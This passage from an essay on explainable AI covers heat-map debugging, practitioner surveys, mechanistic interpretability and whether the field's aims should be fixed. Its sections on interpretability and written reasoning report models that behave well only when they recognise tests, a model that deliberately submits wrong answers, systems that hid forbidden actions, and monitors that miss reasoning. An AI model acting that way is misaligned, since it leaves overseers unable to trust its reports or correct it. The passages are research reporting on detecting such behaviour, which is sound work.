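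One reply is that developers are users too. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test whether explanations help people debug and audit models, using anything from interviews to controlled experiments. The 2016 paper on LIME, which Biecek and Samek cite as an influential example of RED XAI, already includes such a test, and its picture of a misclassified husky comes from that study. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. At first, 10 of them trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which parts of the images mattered to the model, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered twice, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably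 not most of it.

Such tests are also needed when the users are experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

Biecek and Samek's own standard supports much of this reply. If a method's benefit depends on a developer reading its output, somebody has to measure what developers do with that output. They are right to object to testing developers' tools on lay people, and to requiring a study when a computer can check the benefit, for instance by counting how many deliberately planted faults the method finds in a model. It is less clear that the demand for user studies holds the field back. Most papers at the main conferences appear without one, so reviewers can't be enforcing the demand very strictly, although such counts leave out rejected papers.

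### Tracing a fault to a watermark

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's mark, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection. Attribution maps highlighted the mark. The model stopped labelling a horse picture "horse" when the researchers removed the mark, and it labelled a car "horse" when they pasted the mark onto the car's picture.

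Suppose a developer has 500 test photographs of horses, 100 of which carry such a mark. The model recognises the horse in 96 per cent of the marked photographs and 80 per cent of the others. The difference might arise only because the photographer takes clear pictures, but a heat map highlights the corner with the mark, which suggests that the model is using the mark.

The developer paints out the mark and runs the same model again. If it still recognised about 96 of the 100 horses, the heat map would have been misleading. Suppose it recognises only 50. Painting over any part of a picture might confuse the model, so the developer then tries covering a patch of the same size in a different corner instead. The model recognises 95, so the drop to 50 seems to come from losing the mark itself.

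To repair the fault, the developer removes the mark from the training pictures, retrains the model and tests both versions.

| Horses recognised, of 500 | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Test photographs as collected | 416 (83.2%) | 410 (82%) |
| Test photographs with the mark painted out | 370 (74%) | 410 (82%) |

The repaired model scores slightly lower on the original test photographs, because they contain the same shortcut as the training data. Its accuracy improves only on the cleaned photographs, from 74 to 82 per cent, so a developer who checked only the usual accuracy score might have discarded the repair. Even without that improvement, the diagnosis could still have been right, because the retrained model might have learned another shortcut, such as a fence in the background of many of the photographer's pictures.

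The developer needed several of the abilities that Speith and colleagues list: recognising the highlighted pixels as a photographer's mark, judging that a mark is a bad reason to call something a horse, predicting what would happen without it, and intervening in the data. The judgement came from knowledge of horses and photographs that no heat map provides. The developer did not need to know how the network combines its parameters.

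The developer will not run a test if the fault looks reasonable, as a penalty for career gaps might, or if the heat map fails to highlight a mark that the model uses. But if the heat map highlights the wrong thing, the developer loses only an afternoon of testing, whereas an applicant given a wrong explanation may never find out that it is wrong.

### Who uses explanations at work

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used explanation methods (*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, 2020). They found that most deployed explanations served machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than the people the models affected. DARPA had designed its explainable AI programme for end users, but few of them seem to have benefited by 2020.

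Newer evidence is limited. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and let them choose several goals. Debugging was a goal for 18, understanding patterns in data for 20, and increasing trust for 20. Only 3 mentioned complying with regulations. The survey was small, people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and it did not cover which explanations reached end users. So it doesn't show whether Bhatt's finding still holds, though debugging is still a common aim.

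Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly. But 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 8 had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. More respondents had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or popular than because rigorous research supported it. The developer in the horse example could have discovered a bad heat map by painting out the mark, but many practitioners seem to skip this kind of check.

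Even Afroogh and colleagues, who are among the field's harshest critics, call explanation tools useful for debugging, though they count this as a secondary benefit or side effect of XAI. If Bhatt's finding still holds, debugging may be most of what organisations use explanations for.

Outside assessors have begun to do similar work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of the four, the start-up Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

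### Mechanistic interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* goes further than a heat map by trying to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how they combine to produce its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues (2021), quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents knowledge of mechanisms as a way to reach scientific and engineering goals.

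Researchers hoped that each neuron, a small unit that becomes more or less active depending on the input, would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores concepts as combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Alexander, 2026) gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 such pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and nobody could identify those concepts by examining one neuron at a time.

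To untangle the combinations, researchers trained a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It represents the activity of the original neurons with a few "features" from a very large set, then uses those features to approximately reconstruct the activity. Training penalises both using many features and making errors in the reconstruction. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, such as "God". A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for part of the original network, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation.

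Researchers can trace how a model's features influence one another as it produces an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in 2025 that its graphs of these influences gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even the successes covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic added in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that analysing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

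### From full explanation to nearer goals

Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse engineer models completely in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes what went wrong with the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the neurons' activity from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or whether a better score meant more useful features. The team learned more by testing a practical prediction, that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly wrong.

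Nanda and colleagues now start from a practical goal, choose a task that would show real progress towards it, and use the simplest method that works. In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that correlated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

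The researchers needed very little understanding of the model to identify one internal signal and intervene on it, much as the developer painted out the watermark. The 8 per cent figure is also only as reliable as the intervention, which reduced the model's awareness of tests without removing it and may have disturbed other things. But the original tests had stopped giving useful information, and the intervention made them partly useful again.

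Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly because knowing the mechanism makes it easier to tell which of several hypotheses that fit a model's behaviour is correct. A commenter on Gao's post objects that no person could hold in mind all the detail an AI system contains. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, answers such doubts by arguing that people built these networks and can inspect every part of them, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. This is a good reason to continue, but biologists also work without a complete account of any organism.

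Another objection to the pragmatic approach is that great discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use. A commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. The post accepts research driven by curiosity but recommends that researchers check regularly that it is making progress.

The prospects for full understanding then improved. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread their main evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, detects V shapes. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per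 cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is about 90 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The estimates also depend on how broadly one defines a single meaning.

Nanda doubts that labels for neurons can guarantee a complete picture, according to the Hindustan Times, since a neuron for pointed objects might play a quite different role when another neuron is also active. This matters more to someone who wants proof that a model contains nothing dangerous than to an auditor looking for a particular fault. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to examine models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning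 methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An auditor who only asked such a model questions could easily have missed this.

Anthropic's interpretability team had tried to understand models fully for longer than most. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of detail. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and partial answers had become urgent. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody had to investigate why and explain it to the public. Lindsey also fears that more of models' reasoning will be missing from the text they write.

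The team still aims, according to its web page, to explain the behaviour of language models and to use that understanding to find problems that are hard to see from outside. But it has changed its view of how much understanding it needs before it can be useful. Its position is now close to that of Speith and colleagues, who don't recommend going any higher up their pyramid of abilities than the purpose requires.

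### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like an explanation and is easier to read than any graph of features. Unlike a justification written afterwards, it is part of what the model uses to produce its answer.

Experiments confirm that a model's written reasoning can affect its behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning in tests for covert misbehaviour. Removing remarks about being in a test made the models misbehave more often, and adding such remarks made them misbehave less. Editing an ordinary post hoc explanation would not change a model's behaviour, since the explanation is produced afterwards.

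But written reasoning can leave out important things, and a model may not act on it. In one case from the same research, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

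Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are designed to recover what a model's written reasoning omits. One module turns the model's internal activity into a text description, and another rebuilds the activity from the text alone. Training rewards both modules when the rebuilt activity matches the original. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of a test more than 5 per cent of the time, while the written reasoning hardly mentioned it in most of them.

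A description that lets researchers rebuild the activity accurately must contain information about that activity, but readers may still misinterpret it. Researchers therefore have to test the description like any other explanation, for instance by changing the activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the description suggests.

Written reasoning is best treated as partial evidence about how a model reached its answer. It explains the answer to the extent that changing the text would change the answer, and this has to be checked case by case. Like the LSAT explanations, it may still help a user check the answer.

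### When a monitor reads the output

*Technical primer* (2026), on monitorability, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and other concerning behaviour, and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. Lindsey's team says tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

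A monitor that blocks actions automatically should be judged by how many harmful actions it catches and how many harmless ones it stops. Nobody has to understand its output when it blocks an action, so user understanding is not the aim, and a method can do well on both measures while being useless as an explanation.

Human reviewers, however, need to know what a monitor detected and whether it is a good reason for concern. Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The reviewers receive 90 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is real. A score above a threshold doesn't help them tell which flags are real. Like hiring managers, they need to be able to assess a model's output.

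Developers also need to understand a monitor that runs without reviewers, because they have to decide what it should look for and repair it when it fails. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons generally detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, using the neurons requires no labels, and developers can tell roughly what each one responds to, which helps them find out why the monitor missed something.

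## Whether the field's aims should be fixed or allowed to evolve

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have narrowed their aims since 2025, and European legislators have written other aims into law. Some researchers think XAI can't make steady progress until researchers agree on its aims. Others think it is too early to fix them, because AI systems, their users and the questions people ask about the systems are still changing.

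Researchers could fix the purpose of the whole field, the objective of a study, or the property the study measures. In work on the hiring system, the field's purpose might be to make AI understandable to people, and a study's objective might be to help rejected applicants judge whether the penalty for career gaps was fair. The study might measure how many improper reasons applicants spot in ten sample decisions. A team can commit to that measure for a year without committing anyone to a view of what XAI is for.

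### How a technology gets a settled meaning

*Social Construction of XAI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2022) uses the history of the bicycle to explain how a technology comes to have an accepted form. The first bicycles had no brakes, because the well-off young men who rode them enjoyed the danger. In the 1800s many bicycles had handlebars that did not turn, and the penny-farthing had a huge front wheel and a small back one. The paper draws on a theory called the social construction of technology, which uses the term *relevant social groups* for the people involved with a technology or affected by it, such as cyclists, their families and mechanics. At first these groups have different ideas of what a bicycle is, which is known as *interpretive flexibility*. *Closure* comes when some interpretations become stable and the others die out, as when wheels of equal size became standard.

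Explainable AI (XAI) has social groups that understand and evaluate explanations differently. Researchers who work on language often treat an explanation as text that justifies an answer, while researchers who work on images may treat it as a heat map. Ehsan and Riedl think these differences are normal for a young field, since even the bicycle's design had 200 years to settle.

Those who want the field's aims to evolve argue that an early definition would have shut out later work. Much early XAI research treated developers and data scientists as the users, and researchers paid little attention to people without AI expertise until later. If the field had agreed at the start that explaining a model means showing a developer how it computes, research on what a rejected applicant needs might have seemed like a different subject.

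This is plausible, but Ehsan and Riedl give no example of a definition that stopped anyone. DARPA told bidders in 2016 that they did not have to tailor explanations to a user's expertise, but research on different kinds of users grew anyway. The danger probably depends on who enforces the definition. Most people will ignore one proposed in a survey article, but a funder or a conference's reviewers can turn work away.

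Ehsan and Riedl want every paper to say precisely what it means by explainability and to justify how that meaning serves the field's shared goals. They also grant that the field broadly agrees on one goal, which is to make an AI system's functioning or decisions easy for people to understand. They therefore accept a variety of definitions and methods but treat the field's purpose as largely settled. The bicycle fits this reading well, since closure on wheels of roughly equal size left plenty of room for other features to vary, as they do across mountain bikes, BMX bikes and electric bikes.

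XAI may be slow to settle its aims because outsiders keep adding demands. In *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an article published by France's data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) analysed more than 16,000 publications. They found that survey articles are at least five times as common in XAI as in comparable computer science topics, and that these surveys offer competing classifications instead of an agreed one. Nearly 60 of the 100 most cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Only 10 of the 100 most cited AI researchers appear in the XAI collection.

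Berkouk and colleagues suggest that XAI works as a shield, absorbing criticism from regulators and the public so that model builders can carry on undisturbed. They present this as a hypothesis and stress that no one planned the effect. Their figures fit the hypothesis but would also fit ordinary specialisation, and they give little information about the interpretability teams now working inside the leading AI companies. The practical warning is better supported. Businesses and other interested parties influence what counts as a good explanation long before a regulator writes a standard, so a standard that looks neutral may already favour some of the groups involved. For that reason, Berkouk and colleagues want the aims of explanation methods to be open to democratic debate.

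### The case for settling objectives first

Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024), in *XAI is in trouble*, see the same variety as a sign that something is wrong. They describe four problems: researchers disagree about what XAI covers, lack precise definitions that others adopt, have questionable motives for their research, and evaluate their work in limited and inconsistent ways. They attribute these problems to the pitfalls of interdisciplinary work or to a lack of scientific rigour.

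Whether the variety is healthy depends on whether the groups are answering the same question. A vision researcher who uses heat maps to debug a classifier and a psychologist who studies job applicants can use different definitions without any problem. But two attribution methods conflict if both are meant to show why a model rejected the same applicant and they give the applicant's career gap opposite signs. Unless their developers can say which question each method answers, calling this contradiction "interpretive flexibility" hides the problem.

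Moshkovitz and colleagues give the fullest argument for settling the field's objectives. They say that XAI researchers reversed the natural order of research by building methods before they had clear objectives or ways to tell whether they had met them. As a result, findings do not build on one another. If one team reports that its explanation tool raised applicants' satisfaction from 5 to 7 out of 10, and another that its tool improved a stability score from 1.5 to 0.4, nobody can tell which tool is better or what a third team should build on. If both had reported how many of ten unfair rejections applicants could identify, a reader could compare the tools. About three-quarters of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed claim to compare their work with existing methods, but the comparisons use measures whose importance no one has established.

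The field lacks definitions both for the word "explanation" and for the settings of individual methods. LIME's users, for example, have to choose how far to vary an input, without a definition of what that choice means for the person reading the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer counterfactual explanations as a better model because the objective is exact, namely to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the output.

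*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* is less strict than its title suggests. It allows researchers to keep developing methods, starting from either a property they want or a practical problem, as long as definitions, properties, evaluations and uses eventually fit together. It criticizes research that is presented as useful to someone but never tested for that usefulness, and largely exempts research on model internals whose main goal is to understand deep learning.

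Moshkovitz and colleagues turn this into a checklist. A paper on a counterfactual tool for job applicants would pass if it:

- defined what the tool explains and to whom, such as the smallest change that would have put this applicant on the shortlist
- made a claim that an experiment could refute, for instance that applicants who use the tool predict the effect of a change more accurately
- tested whether the explanations match the model, here by running the altered applications through it
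- described a concrete use, rather than saying vaguely that the tool helps trust
- tested the tool on applicants in the intended setting or, failing that, used a score that tests with people had already validated

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a single paper may not meet all five items on their checklist. Most of the items only require researchers to be clear, so they would exclude very little good work. The requirement to test faithfulness is more likely to exclude good work. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede in a footnote that faithfulness may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one output. For example, the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze lets a person check the answer whether or not the system found it that way. A reviewer who applied the checklist mechanically would mark that explanation down, which is the kind of exclusion that Ehsan and Riedl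 fear.

### Objections to putting foundations first

One objection is that the field is too immature. If many current methods are broken, theory about them is wasted effort, and researchers should discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that laying foundations can mean setting goals and tests for future methods, not just proving theorems about existing ones. This answers the objection as stated, because a test of whether applicants can spot unfair rejections would still be useful after any particular attribution method was abandoned. The reply is less convincing for goals tied to one kind of system. A framework written in 2016 for classifiers that output a single label would not have helped much with AI agents that carry out long tasks.

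Another objection is that quick empirical work is useful sooner, since practitioners can use a rough method today while foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that well-developed principles may eventually bring larger advances than any series of small improvements, and would reduce the effort wasted on dead ends. They give no example from XAI in which this prediction came true. Their own survey would have supported a stronger reply. Many respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and people learn from rapid trial and error only if they can recognise an error. The developer who painted out the photographer's mark could learn quickly because the model's accuracy on the altered pictures was a clear test.

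The remaining objection is that consensus in XAI might emerge from building things, just as deep learning advanced through methods that nobody could fully justify and that theory is still catching up with. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because models' predictions improved on benchmarks that everyone used. XAI has no such measure, so more methods are likely to add to the confusion.

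Ehsan and Riedl draw the opposite lesson from much the same history. They argue that XAI can advance without agreeing on what "explainability" means, because AI research came so far without agreeing on what "intelligence" means. Both points are correct and compatible. AI researchers left their overall goal undefined but fixed particular tasks and ways of scoring them. That precedent supports leaving the definition of explainability open while settling measures for specific tasks, but it doesn't support leaving both open.

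Some researchers have also made progress when it was hard to tell which results were real. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks interpretability research, Christopher Potts of Stanford compares interpretability with post-training, the stage at which developers refine a language model after its initial training. Some post-training papers also reported breakthroughs while others blamed the results on contaminated data, but researchers carried on successfully without declaring a crisis. Post-training is an awkward precedent for XAI, though, because companies could see whether the refined models were more useful to their customers.

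### What practitioners say they want

If people who use explanation methods agreed on an aim, the field might adopt it. The table shows the goals that respondents named in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, with 95 per cent ranges calculated as if the respondents were a random sample. It also shows the answers of nine further people who used only interpretable models.

| Goal of the explanations | 34 users of post hoc methods | 95% range | 9 users of interpretable models only |
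|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% | 42–74% | 8 |
| Increasing trust | 58.8% | 42–74% | 7 |
| Debugging and improving models | 52.9% | 37–69% | 5 |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% | 3–23% | 1 |

No goal dominated, and the sample was too small to rank the top three. Respondents chose 1.8 of these goals on average, so a single project often had more than one. Machine learning researchers and practitioners were an intended audience for 62 per cent of respondents, experts in other fields for 50 per cent, and non-experts for 29 per cent.

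The respondents were not randomly selected, and 71 per cent worked at universities and 18 per cent in industry. Academics seldom have to satisfy a regulator, which may explain much of the low figure for compliance. The reported answers also cover only four goals, which don't include fairness or helping people contest a decision, so the survey can't show how many respondents cared about either.

Moshkovitz and colleagues left the nine out of their main results because questions about choosing and checking post hoc methods did not apply to them. Including them would barely change the goals reported, but it would make explanations look more successful, since seven of the nine said their explanations had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34.

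The respondents' methods varied even more than their goals. They reported 40 distinct methods, and their 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques. Eight said they had not known which method to choose. Different goals would justify some of this variety, but 24 uses of attribution probably did not need 16 techniques.

A survey like this describes what people currently do. Even a large, representative one would not show what XAI ought to be for, because rejected applicants do not run explainability projects and so would not be in the sample.

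### One benchmark or many

Computer vision researchers compared their models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Srinivas (2026), a lead author of the paper with Moshkovitz, recalls in the personal essay *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that everybody accepted progress on ImageNet as progress in computer vision, and hopes that XAI will one day have an equivalent.

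The hope comes from disappointment with a 2023 workshop on practical uses of XAI, run by Srinivas and several of the later co-authors, who were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. One that stood out used XAI to improve the manufacture of solar cells. Srinivas is not sure that explanation methods let anyone do something new that would otherwise be hard. Even so, according to the essay, a paper that misses some items on the checklist isn't bad, although authors should consider removing any claim that no experiment could easily refute.

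The joint paper, by contrast, argues that tests with people should not share one universal benchmark, because tasks, users and standards of success vary too much. But its appendix lists the search for XAI's "Imagenet" as an open problem. These positions may be compatible, because Srinivas's challenge would measure understanding of model internals, while the paper's objection concerns tests of whether explanations help people with a task. For example, researchers could plant 50 known faults in a set of models and count how many each method exposes. This would compare debugging tools fairly but would be useless for comparing explanations meant for job applicants. If conferences rewarded only this score, fewer researchers would work on applicants' problems.

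Buchholz's means-end account gives a principled reason to expect several benchmarks. On this account, a project has to specify a topic (what to explain), a stakeholder (to whom), and a goal (why) before anyone can judge the instrument (how). Changing the topic, stakeholder, or goal can change which instrument is right. A counterfactual may be a good way to help an applicant contest a rejection but a poor way to help them succeed next time, because a model's formula need not match how the world works. Suppose an applicant on 43 points learns that a safety certificate would add three. If the course requires five months away from work, the resulting career gap might take three points off, leaving the applicant on 43.

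Buchholz concludes that the field is less fragmented than it looks, since researchers who disagree about methods are often pursuing different ends. But methods with the same topic, audience and goal also contradict one another, so different ends explain only some of the fragmentation. Buchholz insists that researchers state their ends in advance and in detail, and complained in 2022 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act did this. The Court of Justice has since filled part of this gap for the GDPR.

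A team can use the account to choose a method, but not to decide which aims are worth pursuing. A software supplier might specify precisely that its explanations should stop rejected applicants from complaining. Soothing, uninformative messages would then be the right method. Objecting to them requires a view about what explanations are for, so a field that leaves every purpose open has no basis for objecting, however well each purpose is specified.

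### Rethinking the aim for language models

A common early image of XAI was opening the black box to see what happens inside. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that large language models have made this a poor aim, especially for users without technical training. They describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their papers. It invented the authors' names, which they noticed at once, but it also described a framework with three dimensions instead of two, which the paper's own author nearly missed. They point out that knowing what activates neuron 2142 would not help a student decide whether to believe such a summary.

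They say that what we expect of an explanation should change as AI changes. They propose to judge XAI by *actionability*, or what a person can do with the information, and to explain the combination of people and AI instead of the model alone. Their main example is a salesman, Aziz, who follows an AI system's suggested price. The system shows him the main factors behind the price, but the client finds it too high and leaves. Two facts that are not in the model would have helped Aziz more: 65 per cent of his colleagues had rejected the system's suggestions, and a director had sold to the same client at a loss during the pandemic.

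Ehsan and Riedl suggest two other ways to help users without explaining a model's inner workings. A tool can break a question into smaller ones that the user can check, to see whether the language model begins to invent things. Designers can also show where a system's assumptions don't fit its use, such as when a company uses a system in South Asia that was trained on North American data. They compare this to mapping where the Wi-Fi doesn't reach in a house. They report favourable studies of these ideas, including one in which 43 AI users took part in the design, but give no figures for how much people's decisions improved.

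The argument holds up better for end users than for developers. Information about a single neuron is still of little use to a hiring manager. But Ehsan and Riedl also wrote that even if someone opened a large model, "we will not understand what we see". By late 2026, work by Cammarata and by Anthropic's interpretability team had shown that this was too pessimistic. If the whole field had stopped looking inside models in 2024, it would have missed those results. A field that allows its aims to evolve can still make mistakes, because researchers can also abandon an aim too early.

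### Where the disagreement lies

Once purpose, study objective and measured property are separated, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

| What could be fixed | Who would fix it, and how | Who would leave it open, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The field's purpose | Weber and colleagues count disagreement about XAI's scope and definitions as a fault | Ehsan and Riedl think a broad shared goal is enough for now |
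| A study's objective | Ehsan and Riedl, Moshkovitz and colleagues and Buchholz all want researchers to state it precisely | Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt basic research on model internals from their criticism |
| The measured property | Srinivas hopes for one common challenge eventually | Moshkovitz and colleagues would choose a measure for each task and test it on people |

The dispute over the field's purpose is mostly about how much detail researchers need to agree on. In their manifesto, Longo and colleagues try to coordinate the field without defining it. The nineteen authors, who come from philosophy and law as well as computer science, list 27 open problems in nine categories to synchronise research agendas. They call the manifesto a proposal open to discussion, and its first category, on explaining new types of AI, is based on the assumption that the subject will keep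 changing. Such an agenda can show researchers what others are working on, but with 27 problems on it, it settles very few arguments about what to do next.

Nearly everyone agrees that a study should state its objective, but few of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined formally define one.

The main division is over measures. An essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, argues that standard summary statistics suit mature fields, where researchers have learned what the numbers mean and when they are misleading. In a young field, relying on such statistics can hide the complexity that researchers are trying to study while making the work look scientific. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys and finds that researchers often introduce a metric without saying which property it is supposed to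 capture. Two metrics for faithfulness may then disagree without anyone noticing that they measure different things. The paper proposes something more modest than a standard measure, a card on which researchers would have to declare a metric's target property and the conditions under which it is valid. This would fix what each metric is meant to measure while still letting researchers replace the metric.

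### Kuhn and the idea of a paradigm

Several researchers use the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a mature science works within a *paradigm*, a set of recognised achievements that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to the split between post hoc explanation and Rudin's approach, which accepts only models designed to be interpretable. They compare the two camps to Newton, who thought light was made of particles, and Huygens, who thought it was a wave. Later physics found some truth in both views. Madsen and colleagues infer that researchers should expect today's approaches to be replaced too, and they describe three possible successors, such as training a model so that explanations of it become faithful.

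They say researchers must still stay vigilant about faithfulness, which both camps had taken for granted, whatever approach comes next. In effect, they fix this one property and leave the methods open. Their use of Kuhn is rather loose, however, because a paradigm in his sense begins with successes that everyone recognises, and they say neither camp has many successes.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described the study of neural networks' internals as pre-paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense, meaning that researchers had no shared way to judge their work. They considered benchmarks and user studies as standards, and suggested that researchers could also borrow from natural science and study a network as biologists study an organism. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, answers that mechanistic interpretability does have a paradigm, that its second wave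 of work has reached a crisis, and that a third wave may be near. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) uses an adaptation of Kuhn in which paradigms need not replace one another, and so presents AI-generated explanation as a complement to existing XAI.

Evidence about how particular standards have affected research is more useful for deciding whether the field should adopt standards than the label "pre-paradigmatic." One could just as easily use that label to argue that the field urgently needs standards or that it is too young for them.

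### When a new aim hides a failure

A team that chooses its objective after seeing the results is more likely to report a success that is due to chance. Suppose researchers test an explanation tool that has no effect against nine goals, the number Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found in the early literature. If the nine results are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, and the team can then publish a paper about that goal. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the figure, but it will still be well above 5 per cent. Stating the objective beforehand removes this problem, and that is a strong practical reason to adopt Buchholz's rule.

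The same thing can happen more slowly to a whole field. If heat maps do not make doctors more accurate, their defenders can say the aim was trust. If that trust is unwarranted, they can say the aim was compliance. Each aim may be reasonable, and different people may be making each claim, so the field can avoid ever counting a failure even if everyone is honest.

Ehsan and Riedl are more open than this about their change of aim in 2024. They announce it, cite studies in which popular methods proved ineffective, and give a reason that does not depend on those failures, which is that the systems themselves have changed. But their new standard, actionability, is harder to fail, because almost any information increases what a person can do in some way. Testing it requires a specific action and a measure of success. They also say that XAI systems without the intended impact have often neglected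 human-centred principles. That may be true, but to support it someone would have to count the systems that followed the principles and failed anyway.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is a better example. When its prediction about sparse autoencoders turned out to be mostly wrong, the team said so and changed its approach. Its earlier aim had led to a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong, and the team could learn from the failure because it did not redefine success.

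### When an old aim preserves a mistake

Fixed measures have also done harm. The photographer's mark that identified the horse pictures was in a standard image collection that many researchers used to compare their models. A model that relied on the mark scored well, so a team aiming only for a good benchmark score had no reason to fix it. ImageNet's success shows that a common test can help a field, but the test's defects also affect everyone who trains for it.

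Fixing a definition can do similar harm. Many language networks use *attention*, a set of weights that determines how much each position in a text contributes to the next step. The weights are easy to read, so researchers treated them as an explanation of which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues point out that the network may already have mixed information between positions before it applies the weights, so a large weight on the word "gap" in a CV could partly reflect the words "parental leave" beside it. Researchers discovered this problem by comparing attention with other evidence about what the model used. If the field had defined attention weights as the explanation, researchers would have had nothing to compare them with.

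In both cases the damage came from holding a particular measure fixed, such as a set of pictures or a type of weight. The broader objectives, to recognise horses and to find out which words mattered, allowed people to see that the measure was faulty. This suggests holding objectives steady for longer than measures. But an objective can also be wrong. A company that aims only to predict how past managers would have rated applicants will preserve those managers' prejudices, however good its measures are.

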